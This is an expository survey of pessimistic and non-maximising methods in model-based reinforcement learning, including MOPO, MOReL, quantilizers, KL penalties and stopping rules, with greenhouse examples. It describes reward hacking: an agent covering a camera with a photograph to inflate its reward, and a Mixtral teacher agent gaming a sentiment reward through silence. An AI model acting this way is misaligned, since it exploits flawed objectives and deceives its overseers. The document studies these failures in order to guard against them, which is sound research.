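A guardrail tests a plan's predicted states in the same way whether the world model has data on many similar situations or almost none. But a planner tends to find plans whose value its model overestimates, and a model's errors are usually largest where it has the least data. Advocates of pessimism conclude that the agent should penalise uncertain plans by scoring each plan on a low estimate of its value, such as the lowest that any plausible model gives.

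A better model would help, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that when there are many policies to choose from, an imperfect model will almost always rank some of them in the wrong order.

An agent can estimate its uncertainty with an *ensemble*, a set of world models trained on the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere. Suppose four models are trained on greenhouse records that cover temperatures from 15 to 30 degrees.

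| Plan | Predicted growth per week (cm) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the greenhouse at 25 degrees | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.07 |
| Heat it to 45 degrees | 12, 3, 8, 1 | 6.0 | 4.3 |

A planner that chooses the plan with the highest average predicted score heats the greenhouse and kills the plants. If it first subtracts the standard deviation of the predictions from each average, leaving the temperature alone scores 3.9 and heating scores 1.7, so it doesn't heat the greenhouse.

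### Two methods from 2020

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try anything out while it learns, so it never gets the experience that would correct a mistake in its world model. Two research groups proposed pessimistic methods for this problem in May 2020.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtracted a penalty from the predicted reward at each step:

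r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here r̂(s, a) is the predicted reward for taking action a in state s, u(s, a) measures the model's uncertainty about what happens next, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The agent then learns a policy inside the world model as usual, but with the penalised rewards.

A wrong prediction matters only if the predicted next state is worth more or less than the real one. Yu and colleagues proved that a model overrates a policy by the discounted sum of these differences in value, averaged over simulated runs. If u(s, a) is never smaller than the model's error and λ is large enough, the penalised total can't exceed what the policy would really earn on average.

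Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so no future is worth more than 10. If the model misplaces 5 per cent of the probability when it predicts the next state, the predicted value of that state is too high by at most 0.5, or 0.45 after discounting. Under the theory, the penalty at that step is then 0.45. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty would be 4.95, almost five times the largest reward possible in one step.

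The policy π̂ that scores best under these penalties satisfies

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λ · ε(π)

for every policy π. J is the true expected total reward, and ε(π) is the total discounted uncertainty that π meets in the world model. The factor of 2 arises because the model may underrate π by up to λ · ε(π), and the penalty then takes off the same amount again. The policy that produced the recorded data should have a small ε, since the model learned from the situations it visits. The new policy should therefore do at least about as well as the old one.

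In practice, nobody can compute a u that is certain to cover the model's error. Yu and colleagues used an ensemble of models that each predict a range of next states, and took the widest range as u. They acknowledged that this has no theoretical guarantee and treated λ as a parameter to tune. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes penalties of this type as measuring disagreement between the models, but disagreement is different from the width of a model's predicted range. If a seed sprouts half the time, good models will all predict the same wide range of outcomes, however much data they have. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original work tried only this estimator, and later researchers compared it with others.

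Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, used disagreement directly. They measured the largest distance between any two models' predictions of the next state:

disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖f_i(s, a) − f_j(s, a)‖

If the discrepancy exceeds a threshold, the method treats the situation as unknown and sends the simulated agent to an extra state called HALT. The agent can never leave HALT and gets a reward of −κ at every step. In the greenhouse example, the discrepancy is 0.2 at 25 degrees and 11 at 45 degrees, so any threshold between those values makes the heating plan end in HALT.

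Kidambi and colleagues proved that a policy's value in this pessimistic model can't exceed its true value by much if the model is accurate wherever the method treats it as known. The model must be very accurate, because the bound on this gap grows with the square of the *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − discount factor), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, true values range from −100 to 100. With an error of 0.1 per cent in the predicted probabilities, the bound allows the pessimistic value to exceed the true value by about 20.

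The guarantee also bounds how much the agent loses compared with the best policy. With unlimited data and perfect planning, the bound depends on how soon the best policy would enter unknown territory. On the same scale, it is about 73 if this happens at step 100 and about 1.3 at step 500. Kidambi and colleagues proved that no offline method can do much better in the worst case.

Yu and colleagues pointed out a possible advantage of their softer penalty. It lets a policy take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states, whereas MOReL ends the run at the first unknown step.

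### Results on simulated robots

Both groups tested their methods on D4RL, a collection of recorded runs by simulated robots. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 100 to an expert. The table gives the scores for a hopping robot and the average over all 12 datasets in the comparison. The column without a penalty shows MBPO, the algorithm MOPO is based on. Imitation means copying the recorded actions.

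| Recorded data | Imitation | No penalty | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 1.6 | 4.5 | 11.7 | 53.6 |
| A half-trained policy | 29.0 | 4.9 | 28.0 | 95.4 |
| Everything seen during partial training | 11.8 | 49.8 | 67.5 | 93.6 |
| Expert and weaker play combined | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 |
| Average of all 12 datasets | 25.1 | 23.5 | 36.7 | 64.4 |

MOPO scored higher than the version without a penalty on 11 of the 12 datasets. The exception was the dataset with expert play by the hopping robot, where simple imitation scored almost five times as high as MOPO. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) says that in practice MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the data contain it.

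A penalised agent can still do things that nobody recorded. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a robot learning to run and changed the rewards so that it should also jump. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new rewards, while MOPO's policy averaged 4,017 with the penalty and 2,971 without it. In a second task, where a four-legged robot had to run at an angle of 30 degrees, MOPO averaged 2,531, slightly above the best recording, and the version without a penalty scored 14.

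The result closest to Goodhart's law came when Kidambi and colleagues compared MOReL with an unprotected planner. The unprotected planner did well at first, but on three of the four robots its real performance could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of improving its policy in the model. With MOReL, real performance rose almost steadily, and the policy's value in the pessimistic model never went far above its real value.

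However, these results don't cleanly test the published method. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that MOReL's released code has no HALT state, uses a noticeably different penalty from the paper's, and appears to hard-code the reward function.

### The edge-of-reach problem

If model error causes these failures, a perfect world model should prevent them. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with MOBILE, one of the strongest pessimistic methods at the time, by replacing its learned model with the true rules of the simulation. A perfect model leaves no uncertainty about the dynamics, so every method that penalises this uncertainty has a penalty of zero and reduces to the same procedure.

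| Robot and data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true rules | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, half-trained | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, half-trained | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Walker, half-trained | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Halfcheetah, with expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, with expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
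| Walker, with expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

With the true rules, MOBILE's score dropped by more than 80 per cent on five of the nine datasets tested. Sims and colleagues designed RAVL themselves after finding the cause.

The cause lies in how these agents learn the value of an action. They keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward and repeatedly update it:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

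Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would take there. Researchers run the simulation for only a few steps at a time, starting from recorded states, to stop model errors from building up. The agent can reach some states only on the last step of such a run. It uses its value estimates for these states to update other estimates, but it never simulates what happens after these states, so it never corrects their estimates.

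Suppose simulated greenhouse runs last five days, and the plants can't flower before the fifth day. If the agent initially guesses that flowering plants are worth 1,000, nothing in training will correct that guess, and it will spread to every state that leads to flowering. The agent also prefers whichever action has the highest estimate, so it favours actions whose values it has guessed too high.

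Sims and colleagues reproduced the failure in a simple two-dimensional world, using 10-step runs of a 30-step task. Although the agent knew the true rules, it ignored the rewards and headed for an arbitrary state at the edge of its reach. Correcting the value estimates only at such states, which made up 0.4 per cent of all states, solved the problem.

On one of the robot datasets, the value estimates grew so large that justifying them would have required predicted rewards of around 100 million per step. The model's predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the real ones, so an over-optimistic model could not explain the growth. Sims and colleagues concluded that the usual uncertainty penalties help largely by accident, because uncertainty and the share of states at the edge of reach both increase with distance from the recorded data.

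Their remedy, RAVL, is still pessimistic. It trains several value estimates and uses the lowest in each update, so it penalises states whose value is uncertain rather than states where the world model is uncertain. They acknowledged that world models for the standard benchmarks are very accurate, and that both problems could occur together elsewhere. The Doom agent could not have had the edge-of-reach problem, because its training scored whole simulated rounds and used no value estimates. Model exploitation is therefore real, but success on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a method prevents it.

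Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, support this diagnosis. They dropped the penalty and ran much longer simulations, often 64 to 512 steps. The value estimate at the end of a simulation is weighted by γ^H, where γ is the discount factor and H is the number of steps. With γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256. Versions with short simulations failed because they severely overestimated values. The method still uses disagreement between models, but only to decide where to stop a simulation.

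### Pessimism in 2025 and 2026

Pessimism was still standard in this period. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combined MOPO's penalty with a widely used training algorithm for offline learning on real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a version of MOReL's HALT state with a reward of 0 instead of a large negative one. A reward of 0 discourages the agent from entering that state only if it could expect a positive total reward elsewhere.

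Ensembles are less practical with newer kinds of world model. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method for diffusion models, which generate a whole sequence of future states by gradually removing noise. Training several of these models would take too much computation, so the method uses a less demanding measure of uncertainty, similar to MOReL's.

Methods without a world model remain strong competitors. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) compared several methods on NeoRL2, a set of tasks with long delays and outside disturbances, drawn from areas such as industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare. The strongest existing method was TD3+BC, which has no world model and keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. It beat two pessimistic methods with world models, including MOBILE.

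### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

MOPO and MOReL use uncertainty to adjust a single simulated world. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, described an idealised agent that compares many possible worlds and plans for the worst of them. It starts with a countable set of world models and gives each one a prior probability. At every step it does the following:

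1. It updates the probability of each model using everything it has observed.
2. It takes models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a chosen number β.
3. It finds the policy with the best worst-case value among those models.
4. It either follows that policy or lets a *mentor*, such as a person or a policy known to be safe, choose the action.

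The third step can be written as

π^β = argmax_π min_{ν ∈ M^β} V_ν(π)

where M^β is the set of models from the second step and V_ν(π) is the value of policy π if model ν is true. A larger β brings in less probable models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

Suppose the agent has three models and two plans.

| | Model 1 (0.60) | Model 2 (0.35) | Model 3 (0.05) | Expected value | Worst case, β = 0.90 | Worst case, β = 0.99 |
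|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 10 | −50 | 7 | 10 | −50 |
| Plan B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.95 | 4 | 3 |

With β at 0.90, the first two models are enough, since their total probability is 0.95. The agent ignores the third model and picks plan A. With β at 0.99, it has to include the third model and picks plan B. (Cohen and Hutter's rewards lie between 0 and 1, but putting these payoffs on that scale would not change the choices.)

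The cut-off can make the pessimistic agent either less or more cautious than an agent that maximises expected value. An expected-value maximiser would switch to plan B if model 3 predicted a loss of more than 111 from plan A. With β at 0.90, the pessimistic agent picks plan A however large that loss is. With β at 0.99, it would reject plan A even if model 3 predicted a gain of 2, although plan A's expected value would then be 9.6.

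New evidence can change the decision. If the agent's observations are a little over five times as likely under the first two models as under the third, the third model's probability drops below 0.01, so the agent with β at 0.99 picks plan A. But plan B may never produce such evidence, and a pessimistic agent won't try plan A to get it.

The mentor solves this problem by trying things the agent would not. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. If this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. For example, if the mentor's value is 0.7, the agent's is 0.3 and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent defers 20 per cent of the time.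 It also defers whenever its own worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In their example, a mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, but heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 1/2. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. These results hold only in the limit, so we can't tell from them how long the agent needs the mentor's help.

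### Events that have never happened

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns events that have no precedent. Let E be some event, such as the agent flooding the greenhouse. Suppose that E has never happened and that the agent's record of actions and observations is enough to determine whether it has. The agent's designers don't have to know how to describe E. The theorem states that the probability of the agent ever causing E for the first time is at most

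(1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true model and c_E depends on the event. The mentor could still cause E, so the guarantee is useful only for events that the mentor would avoid.

The proof uses an imaginary model that matches the true one until E happens, then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Until E happens, no evidence can favour one model over the other, so the imaginary model's probability stays at c_E times that of the true model. If β is high enough, the imaginary model stays in the agent's set, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore picks an action with a better worst case, or defers to the mentor if there isn't one.

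The required β can be very close to 1. If the true model has a prior probability of 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggested letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the true model becomes more probable. If its probability reaches 0.5, a β of 0.999995 is enough.

The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent too cautious to flood the greenhouse for the first time may also be too cautious to grow a record crop. If the prior favours simple models, c_E will usually be larger for events that are easy to describe. A given β may then rule out many simple, harmless new events without ruling out a complicated catastrophe.

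### When the reward itself is in doubt

MOPO and MOReL deal with prediction error, but both assume that the reward function is known, as *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes. If the greenhouse agent gets its reward from a camera reading, every model in the ensemble may correctly predict that a photograph over the lens will produce a high reading. Because the models agree, the agent receives no penalty for this plan and puts the photograph over the lens.

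Cohen and Hutter's agent can do better because each of its models predicts rewards as well as observations. If the agent is unsure what the reward measures, it is unsure which model is true. Suppose the camera has always been accurate. Then a model in which reward depends on the camera reading fits the agent's history as well as one in which reward depends on the real leaves.

| Plan | Reward follows the reading | Reward follows the leaves | Worst case |
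|---|---|---|---|
| Hang up a photograph | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tend the crop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The pessimistic agent tends the crop if both models are in its set. An agent that maximises expected value might try the photograph once to find out which model is right. Cohen and Hutter gave a similar argument about an agent whose operators type in its reward, but they called it informal and didn't claim it was conclusive.

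One weakness is that the evidence may come to favour the wrong model. If fog on the lens lowers the reading while the leaves stay healthy, the reward drops too, because it follows the reading. Each foggy morning therefore makes the model in which reward depends on the leaves less probable, and the agent may eventually remove it from the set. The theorem about unprecedented events offers firmer protection. If nobody has ever covered the lens with a photograph, the agent can't rule out a model in which doing so brings a reward of 0 forever, and fog is no evidence against that model.

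Caution in one stage of training may not carry over to the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied language models trained first on fixed data and then with an imperfect learned reward. It found that keeping a model closer to its starting policy in the first stage can make it exploit errors in the reward more in the second, when those errors occur on unfamiliar outputs. Researchers commonly assume that staying closer makes the second stage safer.

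### Errors that the models share

Cohen and Hutter's proofs assume that the true model is among those the agent considers. If the agent's set leaves out a fourth possibility, in which plan B loses 100, no value of β will protect the agent from it. The assumption would be harmless if the set included every computable world, but no computer could run such an agent, so any practical version has to use fewer models.

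Ensembles have the same weakness. The four greenhouse models learned from the same records, in which growth always rises with temperature. They could easily predict 9.0, 9.2, 8.9 and 9.1 cm of growth at 45 degrees. The standard deviation would then be only about 0.1, so the agent would heat the greenhouse. Raising λ would hardly help, because it multiplies a number close to zero.

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often lead to worse performance. Search adds to the problem because the planner maximises a score that includes the uncertainty penalty, which steers it towards overrated plans with low estimated uncertainty. Like the delivery robot's clearance check, an ensemble that misses only a few bad plans can still let some through when the planner compares many.

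Such plans are rarer, so the penalty may still be worthwhile. How much it helps depends on whether the model's own scores can reveal a bad plan, which researchers have tested experimentally. Another option is to weaken the search, as *quantilizers* do by choosing at random from a top share of the options.

### The cost of caution

In the example with three models, raising β from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the expected value from 7 to 3.95. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad the unlikely outcome is. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which planning for the very worst case did more harm than good.

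Ni and colleagues showed that pessimism can also prevent an agent from learning. Their agent chooses between two slot machines, but its data cover only one of them, which pays out half the time. The ensemble is about ten times as uncertain about the other machine, so with a large enough penalty, the agent always picks the familiar one. An agent that averages over its models and remembers what has happened can try the unfamiliar machine briefly and then settle on the better one. Suppose it tries the unfamiliar machine for 10 rounds out of 100. If that machine pays out 10 per cent of the time, the agent loses about 4 payouts compared with always picking the familiar machine. If it pays out 90 per cent of the time and the agent stays with it, the agent gains about 40.

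Across 33 benchmark datasets, Ni and colleagues' method performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and achieved the best results yet on seven. On the more realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data, or with medium-quality data that covered a moderate range of situations. This fits the example, since an agent has more to gain from trying new things when its data contain few good actions.

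With the slot machines, however, a bad choice loses only one payout. An agent that heats a greenhouse to 45 degrees to see what happens kills the plants and can't undo the mistake. Trying things out is a good policy when mistakes are small and reversible, but otherwise pessimism makes more sense.

Someone still has to choose λ, the disagreement threshold or β. Benchmark researchers can score policies in the simulated environment to tune these values, but an agent limited to recorded data can't, and Sims and colleagues describe tuning as particularly impractical in this setting. Ha and Schmidhuber had the same difficulty with the temperature of their learned game.

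## The view that the agent should not search for the best plan

Pessimism gives little protection when all the agent's models overrate the same plan. Some researchers would therefore limit the search, so that the agent rarely chooses the plans with the largest errors. Limiting the search doesn't require anyone to know where the errors are, or whether they come from the world model or the proxy utility.

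### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution γ over plans, such as the plans a person might carry out, each weighted by how likely the person is to choose it. It ranks the plans by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. If q is 0.01, the greenhouse agent ranks the plans its owner might carry out and follows one picked at random from the best 1 per cent.

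MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a person and a maximiser. An agent that maximises its winnings on the stock market might cause a crash, because its utility function does not account for crashes. People who trade shares rarely cause crashes, so a quantilizer based on their behaviour is unlikely to cause one either.

The amount of protection follows from the definition. A plan in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as it was under γ, and every other plan drops out. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks plan a, then

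Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Let c(a) be the harm that plan a does, which is never negative. Averaging over plans gives

E_Q[c] = Σ_a Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ_a γ(a) · c(a) = E_γ[c]/q

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm under the trusted distribution. This bound holds even if every harmful plan gets a high score, so the designers don't have to know what the utility function leaves out.

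Suppose a plan drawn from γ is disastrous one time in a million. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer picks a disastrous plan at most one time in 10,000. Over 1,000 independent choices, the chance of at least one disaster is at most 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for plans drawn directly from γ. A maximiser would pick a disastrous plan every time if that plan had the highest score.

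According to MIRI, no strategy that keeps expected harm this low achieves a higher expected utility. All the harm could come from a single plan, so the guarantee requires that no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ. Within that limit, the best strategy is to raise the probability of the highest-scoring plans as far as allowed. Picking the best of 100 plans drawn from γ meets the same limit when q is 0.01, but achieves less. In the earlier example with normally distributed values and errors, the best of 100 plans had an average true value of 1.77, while a quantilizer would achieve 1.88.

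An agent that only has to do well enough might build a second agent that maximises, since this is an effective way to do well enough. MIRI replies that building a maximiser is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize. If people would build such an agent one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most one time in 10,000.

### Choosing what to trust

The bound is a multiple of the trusted distribution's harm, so it offers little protection if that distribution is itself dangerous. If the greenhouse owner floods the greenhouse one time in 1,000 and the score ignores flooding, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 might flood it one time in 10. The forum post *When to use quantilization* states the underlying assumption that people may leave some failures out of a reward function but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

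Good plans may also be too rare in the trusted distribution. Suppose only one in a million of the owner's plans would cure a new plant disease. The quantilizer is unlikely to find a cure unless q is close to one in a million, and the bound then allows about a million times the owner's expected harm.

Developers who accept such limits may lose business to competitors who don't. In the example with normal errors, a competitor whose agent picks the best of 10,000 plans gets an average true value of 2.72 instead of 1.88. If the errors follow a power law, the competitor may gain nothing, because the harder search can do worse than the milder one. But the competitor's agent could still cause a disaster before anyone noticed, and another developer's use of a quantilizer can't prevent that.

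Long tasks create a further difficulty. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, and the owner takes each one time in 1,000, so takes all three one time in a billion. If the agent quantilizes each action separately with q at 0.01, each becomes up to 100 times as likely, and the chance of disaster could rise to one in 1,000. Quantilizing once over whole plans limits the chance to one in 10 million, but the agent can then improve its actions less, because it selects from the top 1% only once instead of at every action.

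MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes, a standard model of sequential decisions, and generalises a version for repeated games that assumes independent costs. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time, so computing such a policy is not fundamentally harder than computing an optimal one. This removes an obstacle to planning over many steps, but the agent still needs a safe distribution to start from.

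### Penalties on distance from a trusted policy

A related method lets the agent seek high scores but penalises it for departing from a trusted policy π₀. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ_a π(a) · ln(π(a)/π₀(a))

With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*. The agent maximises

E_π[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the weight of the penalty. Developers often use this method when they train language models on human feedback, with the model from before that training as π₀. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 is ln(100), or about 4.6 nats, from its trusted distribution.

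If the trusted policy never does something, no policy at a finite KL divergence from it does that thing either. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this makes KL divergence safer than total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Under a limit on total variation distance, only the actions that maximise the score become more likely.

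KL divergence limits the average departure from the base distribution, but not how much more likely a single plan can become. An agent can raise a plan's probability from one in a million to 1 per cent with a divergence of only 0.08 nats. If the plan's predicted score is 1,000 because of an error, this adds about 10 to the average predicted score. A quantilizer with the same divergence could make the plan at most 9 per cent more likely than before.

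Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this weakness can defeat the penalty entirely. Their proof raises the combined probability of all scores above a threshold t to c/t, which adds about c or more to the average score. The table uses c = 10 and compares two cases. Under the trusted policy, the chance of a score above t is t⁻³ in one case and e⁻ᵗ in the other.

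| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | KL divergence, power-law tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

If the scores have a power-law tail, the agent can get the same increase in score with almost no penalty by relying on rarer, larger scores. If heavy-tailed errors produce those scores, the proxy utility can grow without limit while the true value stays no higher than under the trusted policy. Kwa and colleagues noted that such policies exist but that training may not find them.

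They also proved that if true value and error are independent and both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the expected true value without limit. Heavy-tailed errors can eventually eliminate the benefit of a quantilizer as q shrinks, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results also suggest, though its bound on harm still holds.

As in Gui and colleagues' analysis, it matters whether the errors are independent of the options' true value. Even when errors are normally distributed, mediocre options can take the top scores if they have the largest errors.

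Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applied in practice. Scores for text generated by a language model looked approximately normal. They also searched for high-scoring text and found no easy exploit. A policy that produced the search's best result 1 per cent of the time would be about 13 nats from the original language model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These tests suggest light-tailed errors, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible text. In 2026 tests, Gui and colleagues likewise found few cases in which stronger selection made answers worse.

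### When the trusted policy is an imitation

Designers usually have only a model that has learned to imitate the trusted policy, and an agent that stays close to the model can still be far from the policy. Suppose the greenhouse owner never opens the windows during a frost. A model that has seen few frosts may still give opening them a probability of one in 1,000. An agent that copies this model exactly is at zero distance from the model but at infinite distance from the owner, because it sometimes does something the owner never does.

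Cohen and colleagues proved that this can happen even with an ideal imitator. Their imitator considers every computable model of a person and gives more weight to shorter programs. Each model has a variant that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time, then follows a policy that scores almost as highly as possible. The variant's program needs extra code only to recognise the event and search for the policy.

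If the extra code takes 30 bits, the variant starts with at least 2^(−30) times the weight of the original model. The person's past behaviour can't reduce this ratio, because the two models make the same predictions until the event occurs. After the event, the agent can therefore switch to the high-scoring policy for a total penalty of at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats, however long it follows that policy. Cohen and Hutter used a similar imaginary model to show that their pessimistic agent avoids unprecedented events, whereas here such models make a dangerous policy look like something the person might do.

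More data hardly helps, because there will always be events that have never happened before. Cohen and colleagues proved that the simplest event that has not yet happened gets more complex over time, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compared this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

One experiment tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral. The trained agent wrote a teacher's lines, and the original Mixtral wrote a student's. The agent's reward was the positive sentiment of each student reply, scored from 0 to 1. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (pieces of text), and the agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for departing from the original model.

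The agents learned to have the teacher say nothing. If the student then said nothing either, the empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. With 20 nats, the agent used much of its divergence budget to start this pattern, which then continued with little further divergence. With 10 nats, the agent was only moderately successful. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to selecting about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who kept answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence.

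GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7 per cent of comparisons, and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7 per cent. Lengthening the conversations without increasing the total budget did not make silence less frequent, and with 20 nats made it more frequent. A small divergence per token can therefore mislead if an agent can use its whole budget at the start. The evidence comes from only six trained agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had not learned to earn much reward. They acknowledged that the experiment did not test the claim that high-scoring policies tend to be simple.

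The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it. If three models put the chance of opening the windows in a frost at 0.01, 0.002 and 0, the imitator uses 0. As long as the true model is one of the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person.

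The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. It asks less often over time. However, nobody knows how to build a practical version, and Cohen and colleagues were reluctant to rely on an ensemble where catastrophes are possible. They also conceded that keeping an agent close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman agent achieves.

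### When the true reward starts to fall

Another way to limit optimisation is to stop it before the true reward falls. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied when the true reward falls in small simulated environments. These included grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff that the agent could fall off, branching trees, and environments with random rules and up to 512 states.

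For each environment, they drew two reward functions at random. They treated one as the true reward and blended it with the other to make proxies that were increasingly unlike it. They then optimised each proxy progressively harder. The experiments produced 30,400 data points, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The fall was less severe for agents that gave less weight to future rewards. All the error was proxy error, because the planner had the environment's rules. Because the proxies were random, the 19.3 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often carefully designed proxies fail.

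The explanation is geometric. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the possible policies form a shape with flat sides. Optimisation moves through this shape in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the proxy and the true reward increase in roughly similar directions, both rise at first. When the path reaches a side, it has to turn and follow that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

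A simplified greenhouse shows how this works. The agent has six hours. A unit of fruit takes an hour to tend, and a unit of leaves takes half an hour. The proxy gives a unit of either equal weight, but the owner wants only fruit.

| Stage | Fruit | Leaves | Proxy utility | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All six hours in use | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Highest proxy utility | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

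At first, the agent increases both equally. When it runs out of time, it can raise the proxy only by giving up fruit for leaves.

Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule for designers who know that the angle between the two reward functions is at most θ. The agent stops when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its gain in the most favourable direction. In the greenhouse, the angle is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. The gain drops from 1.41 to 0.45 when the agent runs out of time, so the agent stops at a value of 4 to the owner.

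The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it can stop an agent that would have kept improving. The average loss of true reward ranged from about 10 per cent in the random environments to 44 per cent in those with cliffs. The rule also depends on θ, and if the real angle is larger than θ, the agent may do as badly as one that never stops early.

### Aiming for a target range

An agent that stops its search early still has a score to maximise. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, replaced the maximum with a target range. They abandoned maximisation because many tasks have several aspects that are hard to combine into a single reward, because human preferences are hard to learn and to aggregate across people, and because maximising a flawed objective tends to produce extreme actions.

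Their agent predicts the expected total of each quantity that matters to the task and tries to keep these totals within an *aspiration set*. For example, someone might ask it to buy a total of ten apples or oranges and pay at most 1 euro for each. The agent doesn't have to decide how much money a better selection of fruit would be worth.

Before acting, the agent works out which totals are achievable from each state. At each step it chooses a mixture of actions that keeps the expected total within the target. Suppose the greenhouse owner wants an average of 55 kg of tomatoes. The agent might prefer a gentle plan that yields 45 kg and combine it with one that yields 70 kg. If it chooses the second plan 40 per cent of the time, the average is 55 kg. It then sets a new target for the remaining steps that preserves this average.

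Dima and colleagues proved that the method achieves any feasible target if the world model is correct. Their proof covers environments with finitely many states in which the agent can never return to an earlier state. Once the agent has found suitable reference policies, preparing the calculation takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions.

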